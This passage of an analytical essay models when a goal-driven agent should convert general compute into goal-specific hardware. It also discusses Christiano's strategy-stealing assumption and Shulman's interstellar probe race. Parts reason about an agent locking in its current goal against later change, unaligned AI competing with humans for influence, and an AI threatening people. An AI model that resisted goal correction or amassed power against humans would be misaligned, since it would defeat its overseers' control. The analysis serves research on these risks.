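An agent with a fab can put off the decision even when all its finished chips are specialised, because the fab can switch from GPUs to pi circuits by changing the masks. The agent's general capital is then the fab and the industry that supplies it, and the goal-specific hardware is only the fab's current output.

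To see how this changes the timing, suppose that the agent's fabs grow at rate g while they supply their own expansion. At date t the agent stops expanding them and has them make pi circuits at a steady rate until the end. A circuit made early runs for longer than one made late, so the total output is proportional to

e^(gt) × (T − t)² / 2

The best date to switch the fabs is now 2/g before the end, or 2.9 years with yearly doubling. That is twice as early as before, because the agent needs time to make the circuits as well as to use them. Throughout that time, the fabs could still go back to making GPUs. If a thief seized them, or the agent changed its mind, only the finished circuits would be useless for other goals.

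### Thieves, buyers and lenders

The risk of theft by other agents could give an agent a reason to specialise sooner. Suppose its hardware cost $100 million, and a rival would have to spend $20 million on a raid to steal it. If the hardware consists of GPUs that lose a tenth of their value when stolen, the rival gains $70 million. Pi circuits that lose 95 per cent would be worth only $5 million to the rival, so it would lose $15 million on the raid.

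In the model, a risk of theft that affects only general hardware lowers the agent's expected growth rate. If thefts that take everything occur at an average rate of h a year before the agent switches to specialised hardware, and never afterwards, the best time to switch is 1/(g − h) years before the end, where g is the growth rate without theft. With yearly doubling and a 29 per cent chance of losing everything each year, the agent switches 2.9 years before the end, compared with 1.4 years if there is no risk of theft.

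The same reasoning applies to an agent that expects its own goal to change. Bostrom argues that agents usually have reason to prevent such changes, since a future self with other goals won't pursue the present ones. Pi circuits would be little use to that future self, so building them now protects the present goal even if the agent later abandons it, although preventing the change would presumably take fewer resources.

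An agent might also build goal-specific hardware to reassure rivals. Bostrom mentions binding strategic commitments as a reason an agent might decline to develop a technology, and circuits that can only compute digits of pi can't be used to plan an attack. But the rivals would have to check that the agent had no GPUs hidden elsewhere and couldn't quickly make some, as it could if it still owned a chip factory.

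Specialising hardware to protect it from rivals has several problems. A rival may want the electricity supply more than the chips, as the owners of Bitcoin mines did when they moved to AI. It may also want to destroy the hardware rather than use it. A licence lock can deter thieves too, and it still lets the owner use the chips for something new.

Specialising also makes it harder to borrow. A lender who seized the hardware could recover $90 million from the GPUs but only $5 million from the pi circuits. This $85 million drop in resale value makes the hardware less tempting to thieves, but it also reduces the security for a loan. With GPUs, an agent that is still growing could borrow more to grow faster, and one that meets an emergency could sell some to pay for repairs. The disadvantages of specialising are greatest at the beginning, when the agent has the most growth ahead of it.

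An agent that expects no more emergencies could even convert the hardware it thinks with into hardware that serves only its goal. Bostrom's sea squirt does something similar when it digests part of its brain, which it can do without because it has already made its one big decision, where to live. A pi agent with rivals would still have to respond to what they did, and circuits that only compute pi couldn't help with that. Even without rivals, it would need enough general-purpose compute to notice when a cooling pump had failed.

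### Copying a rival's strategy

In some board games, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as though playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

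Paul Christiano applies the idea to competition between people and AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one. They would gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use for whatever they turned out to want.

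If this is right, agents with different goals can all follow roughly the same path while they compete, as they do on the turnpike. General compute is a good example of flexible influence, unlike pi circuits. Suppose one of two equal rivals gives up a tenth of its growth rate to build pi circuits, while the other keeps growing at full speed, doubling its general compute every year. After 20 years, the first has only a quarter as much general compute as the second.

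The assumption doesn't require hardware to pass the transfer test. If an AI grew quickest by running itself on hardwired chips, people could print their own model on the same base design instead of taking over the AI's chips, which might be useless to them. They would need access to a fab, the design and a model good enough to be worth printing.

Christiano proposed the idea as an assumption for use in other arguments and listed ways it could fail. Some goals are easier to check than others, so AI systems that pursue them may be easier to build. Checking a digit of pi, for example, is much easier than checking whether a policy has improved people's lives. Threatening to kill people might also work for an AI that is less fragile than they are, and people couldn't copy that strategy.

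Competitors also differ in patience. Wei Dai, who commented on the post, objected that people may give the distant future less weight than they would if they thought about it properly, and so lose much of what they could have had. Christiano had treated such differences as a one-time advantage for whoever cares more about the long term. In the conversion model, an impatient agent switches early to hardware that serves only its own goal, and its share of the remaining general compute shrinks as long as the others keep growing. Agents that still hold large amounts of general compute late in the competition would therefore tend to be patient, whatever else they wanted.

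Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that the AI systems working for them could judge which resources were useful, so people could ask for influence in general without naming the resources. This depends on AI systems that are both trustworthy and as capable as the rival's, which nobody has shown how to guarantee.

### How much does it cost to carry a final goal?

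In the most extreme version of this competition, civilisations race to settle other galaxies. *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (Shulman, 2012) imagines two that start near each other at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Locusts might seem certain to win, because they devote no resources to happiness.

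Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed, and start creating happy lives only after they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Both civilisations would send out probes that build more probes, and each probe would need fuel, engines, factories, an AI system to run them and a huge amount of technical data. Adding instructions about what to do at the end might make that data a billionth larger. Since the data is a small part of the probe's mass, he suggests that the extra instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is far less than the difference that chance would make.

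A probe could therefore carry the design of a pi circuit and build the circuits on arrival. Its computers could be identical to a Locust probe's, apart from a few files. The figures are guesses about machines that don't exist, but the conclusion would hold even if the real penalty were a million times larger. The Eudaimonians would then be 10,000 light years behind after a journey of 10 billion light years, or a millionth of the distance.

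The argument depends on the race being finite. Shulman acknowledges that if unclaimed resources went on forever, even a trillionth would eventually be decisive, and the faster probes would surround the slower ones. He relies on the expansion of the universe to end the race before that happens.

One commenter on the post also objected that waiting so long takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find it in a human. Another commenter worried that the goal might mutate as probes copied themselves. Shulman expected far fewer mutations than in living things, because computers can compare spare copies and correct errors. But even if every copy is accurate, a probe that learns and redesigns itself over billions of years might come to interpret its instructions differently.

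The same commenter asked what would happen if the Eudaimonians had to defend every star system they settled, since they might have to put all their resources into weapons and never create the happy lives. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make attacks difficult. He accepted that the need for defence could still spoil a very slow plan, such as using a star system's energy over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. In that case, he wrote, the owners could at least use the energy quickly on the calculations they wanted.
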